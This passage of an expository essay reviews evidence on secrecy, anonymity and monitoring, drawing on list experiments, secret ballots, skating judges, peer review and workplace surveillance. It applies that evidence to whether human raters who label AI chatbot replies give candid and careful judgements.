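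The two groups did the same kind of work on the same site, so the difference suggests that workers have different ideas of what a respectable worker would say. Similarly, in a labelling project that recruits in several countries, raters in one country might favour the cautious reply to satisfy the client while those in another favour the decisive one. These biases could cancel in the overall average but still distort the labels from both countries. Kim and Kim (2016), in *Social Desirability Bias in Measuring Public Service Motivation*, also found evidence of bias in a Korean list experiment on motivation to serve the public, so the problem is not limited to online workers.

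*The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment* (Coffman, Coffman and Ericson, 2017) covers people's opinions, including some about the workplace, as well as facts about themselves. In November 2012, 2,516 Mechanical Turk workers took part on their own computers without giving their names. One group reported how many of four statements were true of them and then answered a sensitive question openly. The other group reported how many of five statements were true of them, with the sensitive one included in the list.

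When asked openly, 16.2% said they would not be happy with an openly lesbian, gay or bisexual manager, but the list estimate was 27.0%. The share who did not think discrimination in hiring should be illegal was 14.4% when asked openly and 24.7% in the list estimate. In a second survey of 2,881 workers in 2015, 9.7% said openly that they were unhappy about working closely with a gay or lesbian colleague, compared with a list estimate of 19.4%. These gaps are much larger than the average gap for hostility to gay people in Blair and colleagues' review.

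If the estimates are right, answering an anonymous survey in private is not enough to make people candid. The workers may have doubted that they were anonymous. They may also have been protecting their self-image, although the list format should do little to reduce that motive.

The list method made no clear difference to the share who thought businesses should be allowed to refuse gay customers, or to the share who thought it wrong to be open about one's sexuality at work. Another answer moved in an unexpected direction. Asked directly, 18.0% preferred that gay, lesbian or transgender people not work closely with children, but the list estimate was only 8.7%. Coffman and colleagues suggest that some people wanted to appear protective of children. If so, people hid tolerance on this question and intolerance on others, and a company could not assume that pressure always pushes raters toward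 the more liberal answer.

### How the count itself can go wrong

Coffman and colleagues checked their method by replacing the sensitive statement with harmless ones, such as whether the respondent was wearing a wristwatch. Nobody has a reason to hide this, so the list and the direct question should give the same result. The two did not differ significantly for seven of the eight harmless statements. The exception was whether the respondent's birthday fell on an odd-numbered day. When asked directly, 52.6% said yes, but the list estimate was 11.3 points lower.

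That statement was on the same list as the one about a gay manager, where the share saying they would be happy also fell, by 10.8 points. The method produced as large a shift for the harmless birthday statement as for the one about a gay manager. If there were no real difference for any of the eight statements, the chance of seeing one shift this extreme would be only about 2%. Coffman and colleagues later tested another harmless statement with the same list, about having worn contact lenses, and found a drop of 1.2 points. The two checks are consistent with anything from almost no hidden disapproval of gay managers to nearly ten points.

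A tendency to undercount longer lists could explain part of the results, since the estimates for the harmless statements fell by about two points on average. In most of the sensitive questions, agreeing was the respectable answer, so undercounting would look like hidden prejudice. It would also lower the estimate when agreeing was the disreputable answer, as in the question about children. But a two-point error is too small to explain most of the ten-point gaps. And because undercounting lowers estimates, it cannot explain why the share reporting a sexual experience with someone of the same sex rose from 17.2% to 27.4%.

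Antin and Shaw's American results could have the same problem. If workers undercounted the items that applied to them on the longer lists, the direct answers would look inflated for every motive, which is what Antin and Shaw found. Undercounting alone would not explain the Indian results, where the gaps went in both directions.

Careless answers can cause the opposite error. People who pick a number at random average 2 when the choices run from 0 to 4, and 2.5 when they run from 0 to 5. That difference of 0.5 makes it look as though half of them have the sensitive trait. If a tenth of respondents answered this way and nobody had the trait, the estimated prevalence would still be 5%. Many people can't have answered this way in Coffman and colleagues' main experiment, because only 3.6% of answers were at either end of the scale, compared with the third expected if everyone had picked at random.

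People may also change their count on purpose. In *A Scent of Strategy*, Rinken, Pasadas-del-Amo and Trujillo-Carmona (2024) asked 1,965 Spaniards how many groups they felt antipathy toward. The control list contained trade unionists, multi-millionaires, compulsive gamblers and drug dealers, and the longer list added immigrants. Among left-leaning respondents, the mean count was lower for the longer list. The estimated share of them who felt antipathy toward immigrants was therefore minus 11%, compared with 5% who said so when asked directly.

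Rinken and colleagues suspect that some left-leaning respondents lowered their count by more than one to make sure nobody could mistake them for xenophobes. The count doesn't show which items a respondent chose, which protects people with something to hide but frustrates those who want to make their views clear. Confusion seems unlikely to explain the result, because respondents in the centre and on the right did not react this way, and the longer list took both groups about five extra seconds. The negative result could still be due to chance, since it was significant only at the 90% level. If Rinken and colleagues are right, list experiments may miss prejudice where people feel most strongly about it, which would be another explanation for the low estimates in Blair and colleagues' review. Rinken and colleagues also cite a second review, from 2021, in which list experiments performed disappointingly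 on highly sensitive topics.

A standard statistical test checks for signs that adding the sensitive item changed people's answers to the other items. Blair and colleagues had enough information to test 166 experiments, and 160 passed. But the Spanish experiment also passed, so passing does not rule out this kind of response.

In face-to-face surveys, respondents may not follow the instructions. Kao and Lust (2022), in *Using List Experiments to Study Vote Buying*, ran a list experiment in Kenya, Malawi and Zambia with unusual care. Interviewers turned their backs while people counted, showed them pictures of each item and handed over a tablet for the answer. Even so, interviewers reported that 55% of respondents revealed which items applied to them. This was more common among people with primary education or less, and 22% of respondents said the question was too complicated to answer properly.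 When people reveal their items, the list gives them no more privacy than a direct question, so the experiment may underestimate how much they hide. Differences between more and less educated people may also reflect who understood the task.

List experiments can still be useful despite these failures. Rosenfeld, Imai and Shapiro (2015) tested several ways of asking a sensitive question against a known result. List experiments came closer to that result than direct questions did, but with wider margins of error.

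Researchers could use a list experiment to ask raters how many of several things they had done in the past month, with "chose a reply I thought was worse because the client would prefer it" as the added item. Raters are used to following written instructions, so confusion might be less common than in Kao and Lust's surveys. But they are also used to hidden checks on their work, and some might suspect that this was another one. Researchers could then estimate how many raters had done this at least once that month, but not how often they did it or which labels it affected.

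## Do votes and expert scores change when they become secret?

Votes and judges' scores are more like AI preference labels than survey answers are, in that people know someone will act on them. Votes help decide who governs and scores can decide who wins a medal, while survey answers seldom have consequences. Governments and sports bodies have sometimes started or stopped hiding who made which choice, so researchers can compare the choices made before and after the change.

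### Chile's farm workers

Until 1958, each Chilean party issued its own ballot papers. Anyone who wanted to vote Socialist had to ask for the Socialist paper, so others could fairly easily find out how people voted. A law passed in May 1958 introduced a single official paper that listed every party. In *Land and Power*, Baland and Robinson (2008) used this reform to test whether landowners had been controlling their workers' votes.

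Baland and Robinson studied *inquilinos*, permanent farm workers who lived on a landowner's estate. If landowners controlled these workers' votes, the right-wing parties that landowners favoured should have done better in places with many inquilinos, and the secret ballot should have ended that advantage. Baland and Robinson compared results in 246 municipalities in the parliamentary elections of 1957 and 1965, before and after the secret ballot. The right's share of the vote fell by 16.2 percentage points in municipalities with fewer inquilinos than the median and by 30.3 points in those with more. The difference of 14.1 points is a simple estimate of how much more landowners' control had added to the right's vote in the second group than in the first. The fall was largest in places like the province of Colchagua, where the right's share went from 70.2% to 22.5%.

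Much else changed in Chile over those eight years. The Christian Democratic Party, which formed in 1957, grew quickly in the 1960s and appealed strongly to rural voters. Many more people also registered to vote. If few of the new voters were inquilinos, the link between inquilinos and right-wing results could have weakened without any inquilino voting differently. Baland and Robinson therefore repeated their analysis under opposite assumptions about who had registered and got similar results. They also allowed for political changes that affected whole provinces.

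The timing also supports their explanation. The link between inquilinos and right-wing votes was about equally strong in 1949, 1953 and 1957, then weakened in 1961 and was gone by 1965. If rural workers had been gradually moving away from the right for other reasons, the link would probably have begun to weaken before the reform. But it weakened in stages afterwards, so the Christian Democrats' campaigning may have contributed. The secret ballot may have encouraged that campaigning, since parties had little reason to court workers while someone else controlled their votes.

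Baland and Robinson's theory of how landowners gained this control begins with wages. A landowner who can't watch workers all day may pay them more than they could earn elsewhere, so that they work hard to keep the job. The extra pay also gives the landowner a hold over their votes. In a simplified version of the argument, a worker votes as the landowner wishes if

*p* × *L* > *s*,

where *p* is the chance that the landowner discovers a disobedient vote and dismisses the worker, *L* is what the worker would lose, and *s* is the satisfaction of voting for the party the worker prefers. A secret ballot reduces *p* but leaves *L* unchanged.

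This implies that a good job can make people easier to control. A rater who earns much more from labelling than they could from any other available work has a large *L*, so high pay alone does not make raters independent. Raters' *s* is probably also small, because few people care as much about comparing two chatbot replies as they do about an election.

A secret-ballot law also has to keep votes secret in practice. France had a supposedly secret ballot in the nineteenth century, but Baland and Robinson cite evidence that officials could often deduce a vote from the thickness, colour or size of the paper. The officials then told local notables, who could punish voters who were their tenants or employees. France introduced an effective secret ballot only in 1913.

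### What Russian employers can see

Employers try to influence elections even where ballots are officially secret. Frye, Reuter and Szakonyi surveyed 1,600 Russians shortly after the December 2011 parliamentary election (*Political Machines at Work*). Of those with jobs, 25% said their employer had tried to influence whether they voted, but only 11% said it had tried to influence which party they chose. In a separate survey of managers at 922 firms, 24% reported political activity at work, such as endorsing a party or handing out campaign materials.

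Some of this may have been harmless encouragement, so Frye and colleagues used a list experiment to estimate how many people thought their jobs were at stake. They asked respondents how many items on a list would affect their job security, benefits or income in 2012. The control list contained the respondent's job performance, the Russian economy and trade with China. The longer list added the decision to vote in the election. The mean count was 1.76 for the control list and 1.91 for the longer one, which suggests that about 15% of respondents thought their decision to vote would affect their work or income.

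Employers may have focused their pressure on turnout because it is easier to observe than party choice. In the republic of Marii El, representatives of an energy company sat at a polling station and recorded which employees came. Elsewhere, employers required staff to vote at work with absentee ballots and report back. Still, after the March 2012 presidential election, 33% of workers thought their employer could find out how they had voted.

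Similarly, a company that manages raters can't see which reply a rater privately prefers, but it can see how often the rater agrees with colleagues or with the client. A rater who wants to keep that agreement rate high may try to predict the usual answer, even if nobody has told them which answer to give.

These surveys measure pressure but not its effect on votes. Some of the workers would have voted for the ruling party without any prompting. Reuter, Frye and Szakonyi wrote in a later paper that they knew of no earlier work on how effectively employers deliver votes. The practice has continued, and Meduza's *The Kremlin is sending mobilizers to psychology classes to help boost turnout* (2026) describes turnout drives that were once limited to certain regions and companies but have spread across Russia.

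### Voters who don't believe the ballot is secret

United States law has protected ballot secrecy for more than a century, but in a national survey described in *Is There a Secret Ballot?* (2012), 25% of respondents said they did not believe their choices were kept secret. Social influences appeared to have more effect on these respondents' votes than on other people's. This is only a correlation, and people in close-knit communities might be more likely both to doubt the ballot's secrecy and to vote like their neighbours.

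Gerber, Huber and colleagues (2011), in *Do Perceptions of Ballot Secrecy Influence Turnout?*, found that people who had never voted had the most doubts about ballot secrecy. Among them, 20% thought that information on a ballot could be used to match it to the voter, compared with 11% of people who had voted. While 12% of those who had never voted expected someone at the polling place to ask whom they voted for, only 3% of voters remembered being asked. On each question, more than a third of those who had never voted said they didn't know.

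Gerber and colleagues worked with Connecticut's Secretary of State, who oversees elections there, to test whether reassuring people about the secrecy of their votes would change turnout. A few days before the 2010 midterm election, they sent letters to randomly chosen registered voters. One letter explained that nobody could match a ballot to a name. Another explained that poll workers could not ask people how they voted and that campaigning was banned at polling places. A third contained both explanations. For comparison, other people received official letters that mentioned the election but not secrecy, or letters about the duty to vote. The table shows turnout among people who received no letter, and how far turnout differed from that for each type of letter.

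| Group | Turnout with no letter | Secrecy letters | Official letters without secrecy content | Civic duty letters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never voted, registered recently | 17.0% | +2.8 to +4.1 points | −0.7 to −0.2 | +0.6 to +1.2 |
| Never voted, registered before the 2004 election | 13.2% | +0.2 to +4.3 | −3.1 to +1.1 | −2.5 to −2.0 |
| Had voted before | 62.6% | +0.1 to +1.2 | +2.4 | −0.5 to +1.6 |

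Among recent registrants who had never voted, all three secrecy letters had a statistically significant effect, and together they had a clearly larger effect than the official letters that did not discuss secrecy. The election rules were the same for everyone, so the letters must have worked by changing what people knew or believed. The results for people who registered earlier are too imprecise to be useful, because only 836 of them received any letter. The secrecy letters made no detectable difference to people who had voted before, perhaps because most of them had already seen that voting was private.

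The letters may have done more than correct doubts about anonymity. People who had never voted may also have worried about being questioned by a poll worker or confronted by a campaigner, and two of the letters addressed those worries. Later evidence is also less striking. *Non-Governmental Campaign Communication Providing Ballot Secrecy Assurances Increases Turnout* (Gerber, Huber and colleagues, 2018) tested letters from groups outside government and found that they raised turnout, but not by significantly more than ordinary reminders to vote.

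A smaller experiment tested the opposite message. Before an Iowa caucus, a party meeting where people choose a candidate in front of their neighbours, the political scientists Grose and Russell told some voters that their choice would not be secret. According to Gerber and colleagues, turnout was about 22 percentage points lower among these voters than among those told only that friends and neighbours would be there. The experiment included only 232 people, so the true effect could be much smaller or larger.

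These experiments measured whether people voted, not whom they voted for, so they don't show that anyone changed their choice. But they show that a secret ballot may not affect people who don't know or don't believe that it is secret. Similarly, deleting raters' names may not affect them if the AI company doesn't tell them.

A company that tells its raters their labels are secret may find them harder to convince than voters. Voters generally see nothing that connects their name to their ballot. Raters log in to a personal account, and many have had individual answers returned with corrections, so they know that someone can trace their work. Dowling, Doherty and colleagues (2019) found in *The voting experience and beliefs about ballot secrecy* that doubts about secrecy were also common among people who vote by post. Remote raters, like postal voters, have to trust a process they can't see.

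### Signed cards and secret votes for unions

In Chile, it was fairly clear who was applying pressure, but in union campaigns workers may feel pressure from both the organisers and the employer. Under one system, a union wins the right to represent a workplace by collecting signed cards from enough workers, and the organisers, who are often colleagues, see who has signed. Under another, workers vote in secret, so neither the organisers nor the employer can see how each person voted.

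Canadian provinces have switched between recognizing unions based on signed cards and requiring a secret vote, and unions have generally won recognition less often when a vote was compulsory. This may be because some workers sign a card to please a colleague but vote against the union in private, or because the wait for a vote gives the employer time to campaign. Workers who fear that the business will close or that managers will retaliate against union supporters may vote no even if nobody can see their ballots.

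Moving from cards to votes changes both secrecy and the employer's opportunity to campaign, so the comparison can't show which explanation matters more. It also can't show which result is closer to what workers want. A study of raters would have the same problem separating causes if it compared signed labels from an office with anonymous labels from people at home. Any difference could come from anonymity or from the absence of colleagues.

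### Figure skating judges

Figure skating tried to prevent corruption through secrecy. Science News' *Figure skating judges get a 10 for duplicity* describes an alleged deal at the 2002 Winter Olympics, in which five judges agreed to place a Russian pair first in return for the Russian judge giving high scores to their countries' skaters in other events. In response, the International Skating Union, the sport's governing body, stopped reporting which judge gave which score.

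Under a secret ballot, landowners can't enforce an order to vote for right-wing parties because they can't see how people voted. Similarly, judges who trade scores can't be sure their partners kept the bargain if nobody knows who gave which score.

The economist Eric Zitzewitz tested whether the reform worked. Since the published scores no longer identified judges, he measured how much better skaters did when a judge from their country was on the panel. This measure combines a judge's own favouritism with any votes the judge has gained by trading. Science News reports that it rose by about 20% after judges became anonymous. The rise was not statistically significant.

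Zitzewitz's result gives little support to the idea that anonymity reduced favouritism, but it is only weak evidence that anonymity increased it. Chance could explain the difference, and anonymity was part of what *home country preference analysis* (2018), a published data analysis, calls "sweeping reforms" to judging after the 2002 Olympics. Any of the other reforms could have affected how much one judge could help a skater.

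The skating union began publishing judges' scores by name again before the 2016–17 season. BuzzFeed News then found that judges gave skaters from their own country an average of 3.4 points more in 17 major competitions between October 2016 and December 2017, and 3.9 points more at the 2018 Winter Olympics. Home-country favouritism therefore continued when scores were public. Publishing the names may have reduced it, but the same calculation is impossible for the anonymous years because nobody could match scores to judges.

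Favouritism may have survived because the people with the most power over judges did not object to it. BuzzFeed News reports that each country's skating federation chooses its own judges, and presumably wants its skaters to win. Judges who favoured their compatriots were more likely to be chosen for the Olympics in figure skating, but less likely in ski jumping. Publishing names therefore exposes biased skating judges to public criticism, but also shows federations which judges have been loyal.

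The extra points may not all come from dishonesty. Judges may prefer the style of skating they grew up with, or pay closer attention to skaters they already know, without realising that their scores are skewed. Anonymity cannot remove a sincere preference, and publishing judges' names may not either, although it lets others point out the pattern.

The benefit of public scores is that outsiders can check them. BroBible's *Data Shows Clear Bias In Figure Skating Scoring At Winter Olympics* reports that fans challenged a French judge's scores after a French couple beat an American one in ice dance at the 2026 Winter Olympics. The fans could do this only because they knew which scores were hers. The skating union replied that it was normal for judges to give a range of scores.

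AI labels involve a similar trade-off. If a rater consistently favours one company's model, out of loyalty or for money, an outsider can detect it only by linking that rater's labels to each other. But if the company can also link the labels and attach a name, it can find raters it considers too critical and stop giving them work. There is good evidence from Chile that secrecy protects people from an employer. The evidence from skating that secrecy protects favouritism is much weaker, though it does suggest that hiding names won't remove people's bias.

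### Named and anonymous peer reviewers

Scientific journals ask experts to judge whether a paper deserves publication, usually without telling the authors who the experts are. Reviewing resembles rating AI answers more than voting does, because a reviewer judges someone else's work against a standard and explains the verdict. Journals can also randomly assign reviewers to different conditions, so that other changes happening at the same time don't bias the comparison.

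The medical journal BMJ published such a trial in 1999. Susan van Rooyen and four co-authors asked some reviewers to agree to be identified to the authors whose paper they were reviewing. According to a summary by ASAPbio, an organisation concerned with scientific publishing, this had no important effect on the quality of the reviews, the time they took or whether reviewers recommended publication. But reviewers who were asked to reveal their names were significantly more likely to decline to review.

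In a later trial, reported in *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers …*, Van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans (2010) randomly chose which reviewers to warn that their signed reviews might appear on the BMJ's website. The warning had no important effect on review quality, according to *Open peer review* (2011), a digest from EASE, an association of science editors. The warning may have made reviewers less willing to take part and slower to finish.

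In these trials, identification affected whether people took part more clearly than it affected their work. Refusals alone could still change the overall verdict. Suppose 30 of 100 potential reviewers would criticise a paper harshly, and half of those 30 refuse to review because they would have to sign. Harsh critics would then be 15 of the remaining 85 reviewers, or about 18% instead of 30%, even though nobody had softened an opinion. The 1999 trial found no important change in recommendations, so nothing this drastic seems to have happened at the BMJ. With AI labels, the risk would be greatest if raters could skip political comparisons and those with unpopular views skipped them most often, which a researcher who looked only at completed labels would miss.

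The trials are reassuring about one kind of identifiability, but not the kind that raters usually face. Editors knew who the reviewers were in every condition, and the trials varied whether authors or the public would know too. An author might resent a harsh review, and perhaps one day give the reviewer a harsh review in return, but can't normally dismiss the reviewer. The results would be more relevant to raters if reviewers depended on the authors for their income.

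Reviewers also have professional reputations, which can have the opposite effect. A reviewer who signs a careless report may lose the respect of colleagues, so signing can encourage care as well as caution. Signing a comparison of two recipes gives a rater no such incentive, because few readers would look for the name.

### Aliases on Community Notes

On Birdwatch, the Twitter (now X) programme that became Community Notes, volunteers write notes that add context to potentially misleading posts and rate each other's notes as helpful or unhelpful. In the early pilot, notes appeared under contributors' usernames. In late 2021, Twitter introduced aliases, which hid contributors' names but not their records.

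Contributors had told Twitter that they preferred aliases. Twitter also expected that readers would judge a note by its content instead of its author, and that contributors would feel freer to criticise their own political side without pressure from friends or followers. These were reasons for adopting aliases, not evidence that aliases had made ratings more honest. Comparing notes from before and after the change would not show whether they had, because the programme was also growing and recruiting different people.

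Signed scores identify the rater to everyone who sees them, but an alias on X hides the contributor's identity only from the public, because the company can still connect the alias to an account. Anyone can read the notes written under one alias and see whether the contributor always takes the same side, but they can't easily punish the person behind it.

Aliases may be enough for contributors who mainly worry about an angry follower. Paid raters would gain less from them if the vendor could link the aliases to their names, because the vendor also decides whether they get more work.

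## Does monitoring make raters more careful?

People who sign their answers may adjust them to please an audience, but they may also answer more carefully. A rater whose name is on a label has a reason to read both replies to the end, because someone could ask about the label later, while an anonymous rater can skim without consequence. Survey researchers call this kind of shortcut satisficing, or giving an answer that is just good enough, with little thought.

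Suppose 70% of raters would prefer reply A to reply B if they read both properly. If a fifth of the raters skim and pick at random, A gets 0.8 × 70% + 0.2 × 50% = 66% of the labels. This carelessness shrinks A's lead but doesn't reverse it, whereas enough pressure in favour of B could. If raters who skim tend to pick the longer reply instead of choosing at random, they also bias the labels.

### Named and anonymous students

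People often admit to more disreputable attitudes and behaviour in anonymous questionnaires. Lelkes, Krosnick and colleagues (2012) pointed out in *Complete anonymity compromises the accuracy of self-reports* that more admissions do not necessarily mean more accurate answers, although many researchers have assumed that anonymity makes people more honest. Anonymity may reduce people's motivation to think as well as their urge to look good.

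In the first of three studies, 73 students answered questions either under their names or anonymously. Named students gave slightly more flattering answers, averaging 3.76 out of 7 compared with 3.25, but the difference was not statistically significant. The students also reported how many websites they had visited, which the researchers could check. Named students were off by 0.70 sites on average and anonymous students by 1.67. Across the three studies, all of students, anonymity sometimes led people to report more undesirable things about themselves, but in every study it made their answers less accurate and increased satisficing (answering with less effort).

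These results are evidence against the assumption that anonymous labels must be better, but the samples were small. The first study had 73 people and could easily have missed a real difference in flattering answers, so it doesn't show that using names is harmless. Counting websites also has a correct answer that people have little reason to hide, so it is more like checking facts than choosing between two replies about a wealth tax.

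Also, unlike most raters, students who answered anonymously couldn't get into trouble for careless answers. A vendor could still trace careless labels to a rater whose name was hidden from the client, so the studies are better evidence against complete anonymity than against confidentiality.

### Telling people that someone will check

Researchers can also encourage care by warning people that they will check the answers. Clifford and Jerit (2015), in *Do Attempts to Improve Respondent Attention Increase Social Desirability Bias?*, tested four messages in an online survey of 1,168 Americans:

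- The *audit* message said that the researchers check responses carefully and might not be able to use data from people who got some simple test questions wrong.
- The *anonymity* message was the same but added a reminder that responses would remain anonymous.
- The *commitment* message asked respondents whether they were willing to read carefully and answer as well as they could.
- The *feedback* message promised to show respondents how their opinions compared with those of the whole country.

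A fifth group saw no message. The survey had two attention tests, which looked like ordinary questions but told respondents to ignore the question and select a particular option. It also had seven questions with a socially desirable answer, on subjects such as voting, racial attitudes and texting while driving. People who saw no message gave an average of 4.46 desirable answers. The last two columns of the table show how much each message changed that number at the highest and lowest levels of education, calculated from Clifford and Jerit's statistical model.

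| Message | Passed first test | Passed second test | Change in desirable answers, university graduates | Change, people who did not finish high school |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 38% | 64% | – | – |
| Audit | 66% | 79% | +0.1 | −0.4 |
| Anonymity | 63% | 77% | 0.0 | −0.1 |
| Commitment | 46% | 76% | +0.4 | −0.6 |
| Feedback | 39% | 69% | +0.4 | −0.7 |

The audit message worked best. People who saw it also spent longer on the survey and skipped fewer questions. No message raised the average number of socially desirable answers across the whole sample, contrary to what Clifford and Jerit had expected.

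The average combined opposite changes at different education levels, however. Among graduates, the commitment and feedback messages each added about 0.4 desirable answers. Clifford and Jerit considered whether graduates were reporting more accurately, since educated people are more likely to vote and to hold the approved attitudes. They checked two of the answers against electoral records. Among graduates who had not voted, the feedback message raised the share who falsely claimed to have voted by 31 percentage points. People with less education tended to become more accurate about whether they were registered. These estimates are imprecise because the sample contained only 565 non-voters and 163 unregistered people, split between five groups.

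This kind of change could mislead someone comparing groups of raters. The correlation between education and voting was 0.22 in the official records, 0.13 in the answers of people who saw no message, and between 0.17 and 0.42 in the answers of people who saw one. A company that warned its raters might conclude that graduates and non-graduates want different things from a chatbot, when part of the difference came from the warning.

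The anonymity message is the most interesting for labelling because it raised the pass rate on the first test almost as much as the audit message did, even though it promised that nobody would know who had answered. This suggests that people can be careful without being identifiable, as long as they think someone will notice whether they are paying attention. The audit message did not threaten to identify anyone, so this isn't a clean comparison of named and anonymous people. Still, the result weakens the argument that raters need their names on their labels to take the work seriously.

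The audit message was about whether people had read the questions, not about checking their opinions or whether they had really voted. Hanmer, Banks and White (2014), in *Experiments to Reduce the Over-Reporting of Voting*, tested a warning that the answer itself would be checked. After the 2010 midterm election, they asked 2,517 American adults in a web survey whether they had voted. They told one randomly chosen group that public records show who voted, though not for whom, and that the researchers would check answers against those records. They told another group only that some people who say they voted did not. The rest got a standard question.

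Among nonvoters, 24.8% of those asked the standard question claimed to have voted, compared with 17.2% of those told about the records check. The share of all respondents whose answers matched the records rose from 85.5% to 89.6%. With the milder hint, just over 20% of nonvoters claimed to have voted, but chance could explain that drop. Neither message noticeably increased the number of people who refused to answer or dropped out.

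Hanmer and colleagues think the warning worked because most non-voters would rather admit to missing an election than look like they lied about it. The warning may also have prompted people to search their memories more thoroughly, which would improve accuracy even among those who weren't trying to mislead anyone.

Here, making people more identifiable reduced sensitivity bias. Someone who wants to look good gains little from a false answer if the researcher is about to find out the truth. But this depends on having a record to check the answer against. An auditor can check whether a chatbot reply gives the wrong date for a battle, but has no record of which reply a rater really preferred. If the auditor compares the rater's preference with the client's, the rater's safest option is to guess what the client would choose.

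### What the audience is known to want

In psychology, accountability is people's expectation that they may have to justify their views to others. Psych Safety's *Accountability*, a summary of research on this, describes a 1983 study by the psychologist Philip Tetlock. People accountable to someone whose liberal or conservative views they knew shifted their stated positions toward that person's, and their thinking became no more complex. People accountable to someone whose views they didn't know didn't shift their positions, but they thought in more complex ways and tried to anticipate objections.

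This happens because most people prefer to avoid mental effort. If they know what the audience believes, they can simply say the same thing. If they don't know, the best way to avoid embarrassment is to prepare for criticism from any direction, which Tetlock calls "preemptive self-criticism". This includes analysing the evidence more carefully and paying particular attention to information that doesn't fit.

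In a study of a murder trial, accountability encouraged careful thought only when people learned of it before they saw the evidence. Someone who has already committed to a verdict may put their effort into defending it. So a rater who knows from the start that every choice needs a written reason may read differently from one who must explain an old label after an auditor questions it.

Jennifer Lerner and Tetlock reviewed this research in 1999 and concluded that accountability is most likely to produce self-critical thought when people learn of it before forming an opinion and don't know the audience's views. The audience should also care about accuracy and about how people reached their judgement, be reasonably well informed, and have a legitimate reason to ask. Few workplaces meet all these conditions. In an interview excerpted by the APS, an association of psychologists, Tetlock said that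 most forms of accountability don't improve judgement.

The demand-effect formula that de Quidt and colleagues used also implies that an audience whose wishes are unknown doesn't bias the rater toward either reply, but the formula doesn't account for effort. Tetlock's work suggests that wanting to do well in front of such an audience can still affect the answer by making the rater think harder about the two replies.

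According to a National Academies discussion of how to hold analysts accountable, accountability may change the views analysts report in public or how they reason in private, depending on whom they answer to and how. A rater's label records only the verdict, so if a named rater picks a cautious reply over a blunt one, the label alone can't show whether the rater noticed a flaw in the blunt reply or guessed what the client would like.

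Laboratory studies may also make accountability look better than it is at work, where people usually answer to someone whose views they know. In *Do the Right Thing*, professionals from several agencies took part in a simulated meeting about advertising copy. Accountability did not always lead them to emphasise the most accurate information, and could encourage them to emphasise whatever was acceptable to the people they answered to. Hall (2015) likewise cites research linking accountability to flawed performance evaluations, which are a form of rating.

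In many labelling projects, guidelines and corrections teach raters what the client wants, so these projects are closer to the advertising agency than to the experiment with an unknown audience. The same audit could make raters think more early in a project but conform later, once they have learned this.

What the auditor judges may also matter. Researchers distinguish accountability for outcomes, such as whether a forecast came true, from accountability for process, meaning how someone reached a judgement. *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017) notes that decision-making scholars have tended to favour accountability for process, partly because they worry that people judged on results become too anxious to perform well. In labelling, raters scored on agreement with the client are accountable for an outcome. An auditor who checks whether the rater's explanation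 deals with both replies is judging the process, and can approve a label that the client would not have chosen.

### Showing workers to each other

Online workers usually cannot see one another. In *Motivating crowds using social facilitation and social transparency*, Huang and Fu (2013) let some workers compare their labels with another worker's during an image-labelling task. These workers produced more labels, and those who also shared demographic information with each other produced even more.

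This shows that an audience of colleagues can increase the number of labels people give, but not that it makes the labels more accurate. Someone describing a picture can add more labels, whereas a rater comparing two replies gives only one verdict, so any extra effort would have to go into reading. Seeing a colleague's verdict could reduce that effort, because copying it is easier than reading two long replies.

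A second paper from the same year, Huang and Fu's *Don’t hide in the crowd!*, addresses performance more directly. Paired workers did better when they shared details such as their names and nationalities. When the pair's pay depended on their joint result, sharing them appeared to discourage workers from leaving the effort to their partner. When they competed for pay, it appeared to make them keener to win. In both cases the audience was a fellow worker with a stake in good performance and, unlike a group of raters with strong political views, no apparent stake in a particular answer.

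### Paying for good answers

Employers can also use money to encourage raters to be careful. Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011), in *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, compared social and financial incentives for online workers doing content analysis, which meant answering set questions about some material. Workers did better than chance, but their accuracy depended heavily on how hard the question was. The most effective incentives combined money with a request to think about how other workers would answer. Most of the others, including the purely social ones, had little effect on quality.

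Thinking about what others will say can help raters reconsider their answers to factual questions, since careful workers should reach the same answer. But it could lead them to give the popular answer instead of their own when the question is about taste or politics. Paying raters for agreement has the same weakness.

A scheme called the peer truth serum tries to avoid this by paying more for agreement on uncommon answers. In its basic form, a worker's bonus for giving answer *a* is

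*c* / *R*(*a*) if another worker also gives *a*, and 0 otherwise,

where *c* is a fixed amount and *R*(*a*) is the share of workers expected to give that answer. Suppose that 80% of raters are expected to choose the cautious reply and 20% the blunt one. Agreement on the cautious reply then pays 1.25*c*, and agreement on the blunt one pays 5*c*. A rater who sincerely prefers the blunt reply may take this as a sign that it is better than people expected, and guess that 30% of other raters will choose it too. Choosing the blunt reply then brings an average bonus of 0.3 × 5*c* = 1.5*c*, compared with 0.7 × 1.25*c* = 0.875*c* for the cautious one. The rater earns more by being candid, even while holding a minority view.

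*Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which the scheme corrected biases that averaging over several workers could not remove, and raised accuracy by up to 80%. That figure comes from questions with correct answers. The scheme also relies on other workers answering honestly. If a rater expects nearly everyone to choose what the client wants, matching them is still the safest way to earn a bonus.

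### Electronic monitoring at work

Employers often justify tracking keystrokes, calls or screens as a way to improve performance. Siegel, König and Lazar (2022), in *The impact of electronic monitoring on employees’ job satisfaction, stress, performance*, combined the results of 63 studies to test whether it does. The table shows the average correlations they found, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means a perfect one.

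| Outcome | Correlation with monitoring | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Performance | −0.01 | −0.06 to 0.03 |
| Job satisfaction | −0.10 | −0.16 to −0.04 |
| Stress | 0.11 | 0.05 to 0.17 |
| Behaviour that harms the employer | 0.09 | 0.02 to 0.16 |

The performance estimate is based on 32 samples with about 9,500 people in total. It was also −0.01 for quality and quantity separately, although the interval for quality was wider, from −0.12 to 0.10. The estimate was slightly higher in real workplaces (0.04) than in laboratories (−0.03), but neither differed clearly from zero.

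*A meta-analysis of the effects of electronic performance monitoring on work outcomes* (Ravid, White and colleagues, 2023) also found no evidence that monitoring improves performance. König's review, *Electronic Monitoring at Work* (2024), describes the overall effect on performance as neutral, and König told Scientific American that monitoring "isn’t going to matter as much as employers assume".

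These findings suggest that watching raters doesn't necessarily make them work harder, though it may in a particular job. The true relationship between monitoring and performance appears to vary between studies, with a standard deviation of about 0.10, so monitoring may help modestly in some workplaces and do harm in others. Many of the studies measured simple things such as typing speed or relied on ratings of call-centre agents, and half dated from 2009 or earlier. Comparing two long replies takes more judgement than entering data, and a supervisor watching the screen can't easily tell whether someone is thinking.

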